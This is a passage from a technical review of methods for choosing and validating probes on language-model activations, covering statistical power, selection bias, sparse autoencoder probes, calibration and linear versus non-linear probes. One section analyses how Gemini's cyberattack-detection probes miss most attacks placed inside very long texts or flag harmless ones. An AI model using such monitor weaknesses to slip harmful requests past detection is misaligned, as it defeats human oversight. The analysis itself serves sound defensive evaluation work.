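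Zhu and colleagues also checked their recommendations by experiment. They repeatedly drew samples of test examples and applied McNemar's test, which uses only the examples that exactly one of the two probes got right. The test's power is the share of samples with a significant difference, and the usual target is 0.8. The recommendations in the table vary because each came from a pilot of a different size.

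| Comparison | Gap in the pilots (points) | Recommended training examples | Smallest training set tried with enough power |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT and damaged BERT, swapped words | 8.8 to 14.9 | 17,331 to 49,647 | 1,024 |
| BERT and GloVe word vectors, verb tense | 0.9 to 4.9 | 158,315 to 4,600,037 | 16,384 |
| Logistic regression and MLP on BERT, swapped words | 0.7 to 2.2 | 801,472 to 7,757,460 | None up to 65,536 |

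In the first two comparisons, the rule prescribed about 10 to 280 times as much training data as was needed. This is safe, but a pilot that happens to show a small gap can multiply the amount of data the rule prescribes.

For the third comparison, Zhu and colleagues conclude that the two configurations don't really differ, so collecting more data would be pointless. This conclusion is slightly too strong, because finding no significant difference doesn't show that the difference is zero. A confidence interval would show how large it could still be.

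When the probes are already trained and only the size of the test set is in question, a standard approximation for McNemar's test is more direct. For 80% power at the usual 5% level,

*n* ≈ 7.85 × *q* / *g*²

where *g* is the gap in accuracy and *q* is the share of examples on which exactly one probe is right. If the probes differ in this way on 10% of examples, detecting a one-point gap takes about 7,850 test examples, while a three-point gap takes about 870. Many probing data sets are too small to rank layers that lie a point apart. The formula doesn't include the variation from retraining the probes, which adds to the uncertainty.

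### Taking the best of many classifiers

If no single probe suits every network, a researcher can try many and compare each network's best score. Zhou and Srikumar (2021) did this in *DIRECTPROBE* for five sets of word vectors on five language tasks. For each combination of vectors and task, they trained logistic regression, four MLPs with one hidden layer and 16 with two. They ran all 21 classifiers ten times each and kept the one with the highest average test accuracy.

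One task was to identify the role a preposition marks in a sentence. The first two columns of scores give the lowest and highest accuracy over ten runs. The last column gives a measure that needs no trained classifier.

| Word vectors | Logistic regression (%) | MLP, 256 and 128 units (%) | Best of 21, average (%) | Nearest cluster (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-base | 79.7–80.1 | 77.9–80.7 | 79.9 | 78.6 |
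| RoBERTa-large | 77.5–77.9 | 73.7–77.0 | 77.7 | 74.2 |
| ELMo | 76.4–77.0 | 74.0–76.4 | 76.7 | 74.2 |
| BERT-base | 75.9–76.6 | 75.3–78.8 | 77.5 | 76.6 |
| BERT-large | 72.2–72.4 | 70.5–74.0 | 72.3 | 71.6 |

BERT-base ranked fourth with logistic regression but second with this MLP. Its average accuracy with the MLP was 77.5%, higher than RoBERTa-large reached in any of its ten runs. When each set of vectors was paired with its best classifier, BERT-base ranked third. RoBERTa-base ranked first and BERT-large last every time. The changes in the middle ranks may be partly luck, because they involve differences of a point or two, and one point is fewer than five of the 457 test examples.

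The random seed also mattered. For one MLP on BERT-large, accuracy ranged from 64.3% to 72.2% over ten runs, while logistic regression never varied by more than 0.7 points. A study that trains each MLP once could therefore get a different ranking if it were rerun with another seed.

Zhou and Srikumar designed DirectProbe to avoid this dependence on classifiers. The method starts with every training example as its own cluster. It repeatedly merges the two closest clusters with the same label, unless the merged region would overlap a cluster with another label. It then gives each test example the label of the nearest cluster.

 

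Calculated from the published results, the Spearman correlation between best-classifier accuracy and nearest-cluster accuracy is 0.82 and 0.67 for two preposition tasks, 0.90 for parts of speech, 0.90 for grammatical relations and 0.60 for semantic relations between nouns. The same vectors ranked first on both measures in four of the five tasks. The top-ranked vectors differed for grammatical relations, but the top two were less than 0.1 points apart on each measure.

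The accuracy levels agreed less well. On semantic relations, nearest-cluster accuracy was 5 to 9 points below the best classifier's. DirectProbe is therefore more useful for checking a ranking than for estimating the best achievable accuracy. It also requires choices, such as how to measure the distance between clusters.

The best of the 21 probes isn't a neutral benchmark either, because Zhou and Srikumar picked it by test accuracy, and 20 of the 21 candidates were MLPs. An MLP won in 18 of the 25 combinations, but with 20 candidates against one for logistic regression, an MLP was more likely to score highest by chance.

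### Unequal search budgets

The same problem arises whenever a new method gets more tuning than the method it is compared with. Suppose two methods are identical, and their configurations have independent validation scores with a standard deviation of 2 points. The best of 30 trials of one method will then score about 4 points higher on validation, on average, than a single trial of the other.

A fresh test set removes the part of this lead that comes from luck. The part that comes from better tuning remains, and a reader could easily mistake it for an advantage of the method. If scores are normally distributed and half of their variance comes from real differences between configurations, about 2 of the 4 points would remain.

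Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, proposed reporting expected validation performance, which is the best validation score a researcher can expect after trying a given number of random configurations. It can be estimated from a search that has already finished. If the *N* scores in order are *v*₁ ≤ … ≤ *v*_N, the expected best of *n* trials is

Σ *vᵢ* × [(*i*/*N*)ⁿ − ((*i* − 1)/*N*)ⁿ]

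The bracketed term is the probability that the best of *n* random draws from the list is the *i*-th score. As an invented example, suppose five linear configurations score 80, 81, 82, 83 and 84, and five MLP configurations score 66, 74, 80, 84 and 87.

| Trials | Linear probe, expected best | MLP probe, expected best |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82.0 | 78.2 |
| 2 | 82.8 | 82.4 |
| 3 | 83.2 | 84.2 |
| 5 | 83.6 | 85.6 |

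The linear probe is better for someone who will try one or two configurations, and the MLP is better for someone who will try three or more. Reporting only the best scores, 84 and 87, would hide this. A study with a single configuration of each would probably favour the linear probe.

The curve depends on the range of settings in the search, since adding unreasonable learning rates lowers it. It also shows validation scores, so it includes selection bias. Because the formula assumes draws from the list with replacement, it tends to give values that are too low when *n* is close to *N*.

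### Sparse autoencoder probes

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, published in February 2025, compared probes built on sparse autoencoders with well-tuned older probes. A sparse autoencoder is a network that converts an activation vector into a much longer list of numbers, called latents, almost all of which are zero, then reconstructs the original vector from them. Researchers hope that each latent represents a single concept. If so, a probe that uses a few relevant latents should need less data and be more robust than one that uses thousands of raw activations.

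The study used 113 yes-or-no data sets, on topics from the nationality of historical figures to whether a headline appeared on a front page. Most experiments probed the last token at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B. The sparse autoencoder probes were logistic regressions on the 16 or 128 latents whose averages differed most between the two classes. The autoencoders came in three sizes, from about 16,000 to a million latents. The baselines on raw activations were logistic regression, logistic regression on compressed activations, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and an MLP, each with ten hyperparameter settings.

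The researchers then asked whether having the new probes available would help someone who must choose without seeing the test data:

1. Among the baselines, pick the method with the highest validation AUROC and record its test AUROC.
2. Add the sparse autoencoder probes to the candidates, pick again by validation AUROC, and record the test AUROC of the new winner.
3. Subtract the first test score from the second, and average over data sets.

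If the rule picks a baseline both times, the difference is zero. With plentiful, balanced data, the rule picked a sparse autoencoder probe on 14 of the 113 data sets, so the difference was zero on the other 99. The average test AUROC fell slightly, so the new probes did worse on average than the baselines they replaced.

The study also covered harder conditions, where a few meaningful latents might have helped more:

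| Condition | What the researchers varied | Comparison | Result for the new probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | 20 training sizes, from 2 to 1,024 | Selection with and without them | No average improvement |
| Unbalanced classes | 19 shares of positives, from 5% to 95% | Selection with and without them | No average improvement |
| Wrong labels | 11 shares of flipped labels, from 0% to 50% | One of them against logistic regression | No average improvement |
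| Changed inputs | Eight data sets, 300 altered test examples each | One of them against logistic regression | Often worse |

The last two comparisons left out the selection step because the validation data no longer resembled the test data. The first three conditions gave similar results on a second model, Llama-3.1-8B.

Choosing by test AUROC would have favoured the new probes, because adding candidates can't lower the highest test score. Even useless additions would have shown an average gain of zero or more. If five baselines and six new probes were all equally good, with independent errors, adding the new probes would raise the expected maximum by about 0.42 standard errors. Under the validation rule, the expected gain from equally good additions is zero.

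Subhash and Josh, the study's two lead authors, write in their post *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* that the new probes had seemed to win on some very noisy data sets when they took the maximum over test scores. When they chose by validation AUROC instead, they couldn't reliably tell which method would be better, and concluded that the wins were probably chance.

In an earlier post, Subhash and Josh reported that a sparse autoencoder probe beat the baselines in 27% of cases across data sets and training sizes, and in 35% with fewer than 34 examples. They picked the best baseline by its test score, which favored the baselines. So the 27% may be right, but a probe that does better in about a quarter of cases only helps if the researcher can tell in advance which cases those are.

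The ranking also depended on the strength of the baseline. Sparse autoencoder probes won on 2.2% of data sets when both they and the baseline used only the last token. Their share rose to 19.6% when they used each latent's maximum over all tokens while the baseline still used only the last one. Adding an attention probe on the raw activations to the baseline cut the share to 8.7%, so more than half of the apparent wins had come from using more of the text.

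A commenter on the *Takeaways* post objected to using one layer for every task. The researchers chose layer 20 because the baselines did best there on average, but at that layer the model may not yet represent some properties with only a few latents. A logistic regression on all the activations can instead combine many weak clues. The commenter suggested letting the selection rule choose among layers as well. Someone replied that this was a fair point but doubted that it would change much.

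Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind also found that linear probes beat sparse autoencoders, in their case at detecting harmful intent. They note that they used the autoencoders to find misleading patterns in the data, which may have helped the linear probes too. The two studies share some authors, so they aren't fully independent.

Goodfire, an interpretability company, argues that evaluations like these may underestimate sparse autoencoders because they mostly use clean labels and test data similar to the training data. The 2025 study included wrong labels and changed inputs, but it flipped the labels at random and changed the inputs for only eight data sets. Real labelling errors tend to follow patterns, so the results with random errors may not apply to them.

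## When validation scores cannot tell probes apart or predict their failures

Researchers can use a validation set to reject a badly trained probe, but the set only measures performance on similar data. Several configurations may score almost the same on it and then behave differently on other data. If the set doesn't contain a certain kind of input, mistakes on that kind don't lower the score, so a probe that fails on every such input can still score highest.

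### Forty configurations with almost the same score

In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to estimate the probability that a reasoning model's answer to a factual question is right. The two models, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-8B, wrote out their reasoning, then gave an answer and a confidence from 1 to 100. The probes took as input the activations at the last token before the answer. They were trained on roughly 10,000 answers to trivia questions from TriviaQA, each graded right or wrong by another language model.

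The grid combined every layer, two places to read within each layer, and 11 strengths of weight penalty, for a total of 880 configurations for Qwen and 748 for Ministral. The paper's totals are twice as high, apparently because the search ran at two sampling temperatures, which set how randomly the model picks each word. The probes read either the residual stream, which is the running total to which each layer adds its output, or the output of the small multi-layer network inside each layer, which the paper labels "MLP". Every probe was a logistic regression, including those labeled "MLP".

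To find near-ties, Xi and colleagues compared the configurations by Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome:

Brier = (1/*n*) × Σ (*pᵢ* − *yᵢ*)²

Here *pᵢ* is the probe's probability that answer *i* is right, and *yᵢ* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better. A probability of 0.9 adds 0.01 to the sum if the answer is right and 0.81 if it is wrong. A probe that always outputs 0.5 scores 0.25.

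The Brier score reflects both how well a probe separates right answers from wrong ones and how well its probabilities match the observed frequencies. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures only the second of these. It sorts predictions into ten equal ranges of probability, finds the gap in each range between the average probability and the share of right answers, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of predictions in each range. If the predictions in one range average 0.85 but 70% of the answers are right, the gap there is 0.15.

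For each model, 40 configurations came within 0.005 of the best Brier score on the TriviaQA validation data. Xi and colleagues then measured the calibration error of all 40 on three other collections of questions. These are the results for Qwen, where the worst configuration may differ from row to row:

| Questions | Selected probe | Worst of the 40 | Model's stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
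| EntityQuestions | 0.014 | 0.079 | 0.529 |
| NQ-open | 0.078 | 0.164 | 0.436 |
| SimpleQA | 0.075 | 0.132 | 0.661 |

For Ministral, the worst errors were 0.093, 0.163 and 0.217. Its selected probe had errors of 0.043 on EntityQuestions and 0.106 on NQ-open.

Xi and colleagues conclude that the exact choice of probe matters little. That holds for their main comparison, because even the worst of the 40 probes had less than half the calibration error of the model's stated confidence. But the choice matters more to someone who needs accurate probabilities. On EntityQuestions, Qwen's probe could be off by an average of one point or eight, depending on which was chosen, and the TriviaQA Brier scores gave little reason to prefer either. The worst of 40 noisy measurements will look somewhat worse than it really is, but the selected probe's figures have margins of error of only 0.009 to 0.017, so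 luck probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

Probes with nearly equal Brier scores can also differ noticeably in calibration. If a perfectly calibrated probe's probabilities all rose by 0.07, its Brier score would worsen by only 0.07² ≈ 0.005. Two of the 40 probes could therefore differ by about seven points in calibration error even on TriviaQA. Two probes may also rely on different activations that predict correctness equally well on TriviaQA but not elsewhere. Xi and colleagues found that probes on layers close to the output transferred worse.

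They chose the configuration for their final probe by its average rank on three measures rather than by its Brier score. The measures were calibration error, AUROC, and how often the highest-scoring of several sampled answers was right. The last ranged only from 74.8% to 77.8% across Qwen's 40 layers on TriviaQA, so many of its ranks probably reflect noise, yet they made up a third of the average.

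Some probes with nearly equal validation scores also perform similarly on other data. Qwen's best residual-stream and MLP-output probes had average calibration errors of 0.046 and 0.048 over the four test sets, with almost identical AUROC. But even a change in sampling temperature can make probes perform differently. In an earlier version of the experiment, the Ministral probe selected at a temperature of 0.6 had an average calibration error of 0.100 on answers sampled at 1.5, compared with 0.054 for a probe selected at 1.5. For Qwen, the same change made almost no difference.

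### Long texts in the Gemini study

The near-tied probes lost accuracy on new questions but remained useful. Kramár and colleagues found much larger failures when they tested their cyberattack probes on very long texts. Their validation data contained only short harmless requests and short attacks. (An appendix lists some long texts under validation, but the main description of the data includes none.) With their weights, the validation loss for these two sets is

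loss = (50 × share of harmless requests flagged + 5 × share of attacks missed) / 55

They also used this loss to set each probe's cut-off between "harmless" and "attack". The formula doesn't depend on long texts, so two probes with the same errors on short texts get the same loss even if they perform differently on long ones.

The harmless long texts averaged more than 900,000 tokens and consisted of an ordinary coding request surrounded by code from public repositories. For the harmful ones, the researchers put an attack request at the start, at the end or just before the last repository. The table shows test errors in per cent. Each row is for the seed with the lowest validation loss out of 100.

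| Probe | Short harmless texts flagged | Short attacks missed | Long harmless texts flagged | Long attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average over tokens | 1.1 | 13.7 | 0.5 | 99.1 |
| Linear, highest moving average | 1.0 | 11.4 | 13.6 | 1.7 |
| Attention | 0.3 | 10.0 | 0.0 | 87.9 |
| MultiMax, 20 heads | 1.1 | 9.5 | 82.1 | 0.0 |
| Rolling attention | 0.7 | 8.6 | 1.2 | 3.0 |
| Attention, trained on long texts too | 0.6 | 9.4 | 1.2 | 1.3 |

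All six probes looked usable on short texts, but on long texts the averaged linear probe missed 99% of attacks and a MultiMax probe flagged 82% of harmless texts. MultiMax scores every token with several separate sets of weights, called heads, and adds up the highest score from each head.

Both failures follow from how the probes combine tokens. Suppose each of an attack's 200 tokens scores +10 and every other token scores −1. In a prompt of 1,000 tokens, the average is (2,000 − 800) / 1,000 = 1.2, which is positive, so the probe flags it. In a text of 900,000 tokens, the average is about −1, almost the same as for a harmless text.

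Taking the maximum has the opposite problem. Suppose each harmless token independently has a one-in-a-million chance of scoring above the cut-off. A harmless prompt of 1,000 tokens then has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, but a harmless text of 900,000 tokens has a 59% chance. Validating on short prompts would measure only the lower rate.

As a compromise, the rolling attention probe computes a weighted average within each window of ten neighbouring tokens and takes the highest average. This reduces the effect of a single odd token and prevents the rest of a long text from diluting a short attack.

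### Seeds, architectures and an automated search

Choosing the seed with the lowest validation loss helped very little. Compared with the seed with the median validation loss, it reduced test loss by a median of 0.003 and a mean of 0.008 across architectures, and it made test loss slightly worse for one architecture. The gap between the best architecture and the averaged linear probe, both with a median seed, was 0.039 (or 0.037 using the slightly higher loss that an appendix table gives for the best architecture). Changing the seed did less than changing the architecture, probably in part because seeds of one architecture all combine tokens in the same way.

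Choosing seeds by validation loss often missed better ones. For one architecture, the median seed had a test loss of 0.038, the chosen seed 0.035 and the best seed on the test data 0.018. The 0.018 is partly luck, since finding that seed requires looking at the test scores. Kramár and colleagues suggest that a better mix of validation data might narrow the gap between the chosen seed and the best one.

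The researchers chose the architecture for their further experiments after comparing test results, including those on long texts. The test data therefore served as validation data, so the winner's score is subject to selection bias. This bias is probably small compared with the gap between the winner and the linear probes. When the researchers resampled the seeds and repeated the selection, the rolling attention probe beat the averaged linear probe every time, but it won against their two other leading probes only about half the time.

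Kramár and colleagues also automated the search for architectures using AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and builds on the versions that score best. Starting from an attention probe, the system generated and scored about 2,500 architectures. Test error fell from 3.5% for the attention probe to 2.5% for the final program. The researchers estimate that this closed about half the gap to the best achievable probe.

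The validation error fell by more than the test results would suggest. Kramár and colleagues believe the large early drop came from "climbing randomness", because some seeds happen to do well on the score that the search optimises. With 2,500 equally good candidates and independent errors, the selection bias would be about 3.5 standard errors. They reduced noise by scoring each program with several seeds. They also recommend starting with small searches and tracking measures that the search doesn't optimise.

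The final program missed 4.8% of long attacks, while the attention probe it started from missed 87.9%. The search score excluded harmless long texts, but Kramár and colleagues don't list long attacks among the exclusions, so the search may have favoured programs that caught them. The improvement therefore isn't clear evidence that an architecture found on short texts transfers to long ones.

### Do simple probes transfer better?

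The Gemini results give reason to doubt that a linear probe is the safer choice for new kinds of data, even though it has fewer ways to fit quirks of its training examples. Two linear probes missed 99% and 2% of long attacks, and they differed mainly in how they combined the token scores.

Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, tested the effect of architecture more directly as part of a study of more than 2,000 probes. The probes predicted how well an answer or summary from Llama-3.1-8B or Gemma-2-9B agreed with a reference text. In the main experiments, every probe learned from 1,800 examples, and the researchers varied where these came from:

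- the same dataset as the test examples;
- nine other datasets covering both question answering and summarisation, with 200 examples from each;
- one other dataset for the same task;
- several datasets for a different task;
- one dataset for a different task.

They used the prediction-rejection ratio, which measures how quickly the average quality of the remaining answers rises as one discards the answers the probe trusts least. The area under this curve gives

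PRR = (area for the probe − area for random order) / (area for perfect order − area for random order)

A perfect ordering scores 1, a random one scores 0, and one worse than random scores below 0. Stacey and colleagues used activations from the middle layer for every probe when comparing architectures. The scores are averages over both language models and three sets of questions.

| Probe | Same dataset | Nine other datasets | Different task |
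|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, three hidden layers | 0.58 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| Transformer, one layer | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| Transformer, two layers | 0.50 | 0.23 | 0.13 |
| Linear, gradient descent | 0.52 | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| Linear, exact solution | 0.39 | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Linear, exact solution with weight penalty | 0.44 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| Linear, exact solution on compressed activations | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.16 |

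On a different task, the linear probe trained by gradient descent did about as well as the MLP, while the linear probe fitted by exact least squares barely beat chance. Both are linear, so the difference must come from training. Variation between seeds can't easily explain it. For the MLP probe on Llama, the standard deviation between seeds was 0.05 in the different-task setting, which is large enough to treat 0.25 and 0.26 as equivalent, but not 0.26 and 0.05.

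The exact solution probably overfit because nothing restrained it. Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 activations per token, so a linear probe can usually fit 1,800 training labels perfectly, including their noise. Stopping gradient descent early, a weight penalty and compression all restrain a probe, and the last two improved the exact solution in all three settings. Stacey and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it fits the earlier successes of converged logistic regression, since those researchers had tuned the penalty.

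These results don't support a general preference for either linear or complex probes. Adding one layer to the MLP, or removing one or two, changed its scores by at most 0.04. An ordinary validation set would have been enough to reject the plain exact solution, which did poorly even on its own dataset. It would have been less helpful with the two-layer transformer, which was only 0.02 behind the gradient-descent linear probe on familiar data but scored half as much on a different task.

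Stacey and colleagues argue that more hyperparameter tuning is unlikely to make probes more robust, since researchers usually tune on validation data that resembles the training data. This is plausible, but they did not test it by tuning more, and their own linear probes show that training settings can matter a great deal.

### Choices with little effect on familiar data

The choice of layer and tokens often mattered more than the architecture. In the Gemma results for short answers, MLP probes on the middle and last layers scored 0.58 and 0.56 on their own dataset, but 0.30 and 0.06 on a different task. The choice of tokens had a similar effect. Probes that averaged the activations over the whole answer scored 0.58 on familiar data and 0.25 on a different task, while probes that used only the last token scored 0.57 and 0.09. A researcher who saw only the scores on familiar data would have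 had almost no reason to choose the option that did better on a different task.

A validation score shows only how well a probe predicts one version of "correct", so the choice of label can also hide a failure. Stacey and colleagues trained probes on long medical answers, using grades from a language model as labels. The probes scored 0.69 on familiar data and 0.46 on a different task when measured against the same kind of grade, but −0.08 on familiar data when measured against an automatic consistency score.

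For short answers, the probability the model gave its own answer, which requires no training to compute, was usually a safer measure on unfamiliar data than any probe. It scored 0.57 for Llama, while the middle-layer MLP probe fell from 0.63 on its own dataset to 0.35 on a different task. Stacey and colleagues combined the two measures. Their method weights them equally for inputs closest to the training data, relies more on the model's probability as the distance grows, and ignores the probe for inputs farther away than half the training examples. The combination scored 0.66 on familiar data and 0.57 on a different task. It did not help with long answers, where the model's own probability was no better than chance.

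### Selecting on held-out datasets

A more direct remedy is to score each configuration on datasets that the probe has not trained on, using cross-validation with whole datasets as the folds. Researchers can then choose the configuration with the best average score, or the one with the best worst-case score if a single bad failure would be serious. With six datasets and 30 configurations, this takes 180 training runs instead of 30. The chosen configuration is then tested once on a seventh dataset.

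A dataset used to help choose a probe can no longer show how that probe does on unfamiliar data, and this is often the main drawback of using it for selection. The first version of Xi and colleagues' paper had this problem because it selected probes partly on validation questions from EntityQuestions and NQ-open, two of the three collections it used to test transfer. The later version selected probes on TriviaQA alone.

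This correction left Qwen's probe unchanged and moved Ministral's by one layer. The calibration error of Ministral's probe rose from 0.024 to 0.043 on EntityQuestions and fell from 0.108 to 0.106 on NQ-open. So the extra datasets may have helped a little on EntityQuestions, but the difference is close to the margin of error.

The number of datasets also limits precision. Suppose the gap between two probes varies from dataset to dataset with a standard deviation of five points. With three held-out datasets, the average gap has a standard error of 2.9 points, even if each dataset has a million examples.

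Held-out datasets may also be too similar to the training data. In Stacey and colleagues' results for Llama on short answers, one method that combines a probe with the model's own probability scored 0.59 after training on the nine other datasets, while the middle-layer MLP probe scored 0.46. A researcher using these scores to select a method would have chosen the combined one, but on a different task it scored 0.22 and the MLP probe scored 0.35.

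Kramár and colleagues found that including long texts in training increased the computing required 22-fold. For a model with 4,096 activations per token, stored as 16-bit numbers, one layer's activations for a million-token text take up about 8 gigabytes. Validation needs far less computing than training because each probe scores the texts only once.

It also needs few texts to reveal a failure as large as those in the Gemini study. A probe that flags 82% of harmless long texts would flag about 16 out of 20. If a probe makes no mistakes on 20 independent texts, the 95% upper limit on its error rate is about 14%. That is still too high for a detector in everyday use, so probes that pass would need a test on a larger sample.

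## What a check with a linear probe can and cannot show

Researchers who select an MLP or attention probe often repeat the analysis with a linear one to see whether their conclusion depends on the type of probe. Some plan this comparison from the start. For example, *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) trained a linear probe and an MLP probe at each layer to test whether language models store a word's base form and inflection linearly.

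The linear probe may score higher than the selected probe, match it, score lower but well above a baseline, or perform at chance. These results support different conclusions and require different follow-up tests.

### The linear probe matches the selected one

If the linear probe and the probe with hidden units have about the same test score, the researcher can claim that the property is linearly readable, but has no support for claiming that the network stores it only in a complicated form. The next step is to check whether both probes could be using something simpler than the property, such as particular words in the text.

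Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, ran news headlines and the names of places, historical figures and artworks through Llama-2 models. They used the activations at the last token to predict each place's latitude and longitude or each other item's date. They compared a linear probe with an MLP probe of 256 hidden units by R², the share of variation in the true values that the predictions account for. Each cell gives the linear score, then the MLP score.

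| Model | World places | US places | New York places | Historical figures | Artworks | Headlines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.881 / 0.897 | 0.799 / 0.819 | 0.219 / 0.204 | 0.785 / 0.775 | 0.788 / 0.746 | 0.564 / 0.467 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.896 / 0.916 | 0.825 / 0.824 | 0.237 / 0.230 | 0.804 / 0.818 | 0.806 / 0.808 | 0.645 / 0.656 |
| Llama-2-70B | 0.911 / 0.926 | 0.864 / 0.869 | 0.359 / 0.312 | 0.835 / 0.839 | 0.885 / 0.884 | 0.746 / 0.739 |

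The MLP probe scored higher in nine of the 18 comparisons, never by more than 0.020. Gurnee and Tegmark take this as strong evidence that the models represent place and time linearly. On world places, however, the MLP probe scored higher for all three models. For the largest model, it cut the unexplained variation by about a sixth, from 0.089 to 0.074. A small part of the information may therefore need a non-linear probe, but a linear probe can still recover most of it.

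### The linear probe is lower but well above the baseline

Suppose guessing scores 50%, a linear probe 78% and an MLP probe 86%. The linear score alone shows that the activations carry information about the property and that much of it is linearly readable. The MLP probe's higher score weakens the claim that a linear probe captures all of it.

The other eight points may come from non-linear structure, memorisation by the MLP or poor training of the linear probe. A control task can test for memorisation, and fitting a logistic regression to convergence can test for under-training.

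Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, compared the two kinds of probe on reasoning traces. They changed one step in a language model's written reasoning and had the model continue from there. The model could answer correctly without addressing the change (bypass), correct the error, or follow it to a wrong answer. The probes used Gemma-2-9B's activations around the changed step to predict which of these would happen.

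Linear and MLP probes both detected bypass with about 80% accuracy, compared with 67% for always guessing bypass. The best MLP probe distinguished all three behaviours with 75.3% accuracy. The linear probe scored about seven points lower, barely above the 67% baseline.

The seven-point gap may partly come from class balancing, so it is not clear evidence that the three-way distinction needs a non-linear probe. Jia and Mu's training details list balancing only for the linear probe. Balancing gives errors on the rarer classes more weight, so the probe predicts those classes more often. This can lower plain accuracy when two thirds of the examples belong to one class. Training both probes with the same class weights would show how much of the gap remains. Balancing is less of a concern for the bypass result, because the linear probe did just as well despite it.

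### The linear probe is at chance

A linear probe can fail completely even when the activations determine the label. Suppose two features, *a* and *b*, are each +1 or −1, and the label is "yes" when they agree. This is the exclusive-or problem, with the answers reversed.

| *a* | *b* | Label | *a* × *b* |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | yes | +1 |
| −1 | −1 | yes | +1 |
| +1 | −1 | no | −1 |
| −1 | +1 | no | −1 |

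A linear probe computes *s* = *w*₁*a* + *w*₂*b* + *c*. Its scores for the two "yes" cases are *w*₁ + *w*₂ + *c* and −*w*₁ − *w*₂ + *c*, which add up to 2*c*. Its scores for the two "no" cases also add up to 2*c*. If a probe classified all four cases correctly, the "yes" total would be positive and the "no" total negative, so no linear probe can do it. If the four cases are equally common, logistic regression sets both weights to zero and gives every case a probability of 0.5.

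An MLP probe with two hidden units solves the problem:

*s* = ReLU(*a* + *b*) + ReLU(−*a* − *b*) − 1

This gives +1 when the features agree and −1 when they don't.

The linear probe also succeeds if the researcher adds the product *a* × *b* to the inputs, since the product alone gives the answer. Changing the label to "*b* is +1" works too, because the probe can read that label from a single feature.

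The network may store *a* and *b* without computing whether they agree, in which case the MLP probe does the comparison itself. Its success shows that the activations contain enough information to determine the label, but it's weak evidence that the network has computed the label. The linear probe's failure rules out a simple linear code for this label if the probe was well trained and read the right tokens. It doesn't show that the information is missing. The researcher should also run the MLP probe on an untrained network, try other ways of expressing the label, and test whether changing the activations changes the output.

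### How a change of labels reversed the Othello result

In the board game Othello, players take turns placing black and white discs and flip any opposing discs they trap. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small GPT model on sequences of legal moves, without showing it the board. After training on 20 million randomly generated games, the model's top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time.

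Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty. The table gives the lowest and highest error rates across the model's eight layers.

| Network | Linear probe error (%) | MLP probe error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.7–28.9 | 25.4–26.4 |
| Trained on championship games | 23.6–24.3 | 9.4–12.8 |
| Trained on random games | 20.4–23.1 | 1.7–11.3 |

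Adding hidden units reduced the error by at most 2.5 points on the untrained network but by up to 20.5 points on the one trained on random games. So training had made the board much easier to recover, and the MLP probe wasn't simply working it out from a record of the moves. Li and colleagues concluded that the network's representation of the board was essentially non-linear.

The linear probes' error rates suggest what was wrong with that conclusion. About 53% of the squares were empty. A probe that recognised every empty square but guessed the colour of each disc at random would be wrong on half of the remaining 47%, or 23.5% of all squares. The linear probes had about the same error rate, so they may have learned which squares were occupied but very little about colour.

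Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, probed the same network but labelled each disc "mine" or "yours" according to whose turn it was. A black disc is "mine" on black's turns and "yours" on white's. The colour therefore depends on whether two features agree (whether the disc belongs to the current player and whether the current player is black), which is the exclusive-or problem again.

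| Probe | Labels | Lowest error at any layer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Black, white, empty | 25.0 |
| MLP | Black, white, empty | 1.3 |
| Linear | Mine, yours, empty | 0.4 |

With the new labels, a linear probe did better than the MLP probe had with the old ones. A separate study, *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023), also labelled discs by player and found that a linear probe succeeded even on a one-layer network.

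Some of the supporting numbers in Nanda and colleagues' table are less reliable. Their linear probe on an untrained network was only 34% to 37% accurate, although guessing the most common state of each square would score 61.8%. That probe was probably not trained properly, so Li and colleagues' untrained network is the better baseline. The layers may also be misaligned between rows. The table gives the new linear probe 90.9% accuracy before the network's first layer, where a simpler test distinguished empty squares from occupied ones only 76.8% of the time. Neither problem affects the comparison of the best layers.

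Both teams also tested whether the network used the board it had stored. Li and colleagues adjusted the activations until their MLP probe classified one disc as a different colour. They then compared the network's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board and found an average of 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 without the adjustment. Nanda and colleagues got an average of 0.10 simply by adding a direction from their linear probe to the activations.

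So the claim that the network represents the board and uses that representation still held after the probe was changed, but the claim that the representation was non-linear did not. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) further supports the first claim. It tested models from GPT-2 to Qwen2.5 and reports up to 99% accuracy at identifying board positions with an unsupervised method.

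Nanda and colleagues describe the original labels as "projecting our preconceptions" onto a network, and add that the line between linear and non-linear can depend on the observer. For example, a neuron that stores the square of a distance encodes squared distance linearly but distance non-linearly. Trying several ways of expressing a label is therefore reasonable, but each attempt is another chance to succeed by luck. A fall in error from 25% to 0.4% is far too large for that to matter, but a gain of one or two points would need to be confirmed on fresh test data.

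### The linear probe scores higher

An MLP probe needs only two hidden ReLU units to reproduce any linear score *s*, because ReLU(*s*) − ReLU(−*s*) = *s*. In principle, it can therefore do at least as well as a linear probe. If it scores lower by more than sampling error, it has overfitted or was trained with poor settings.

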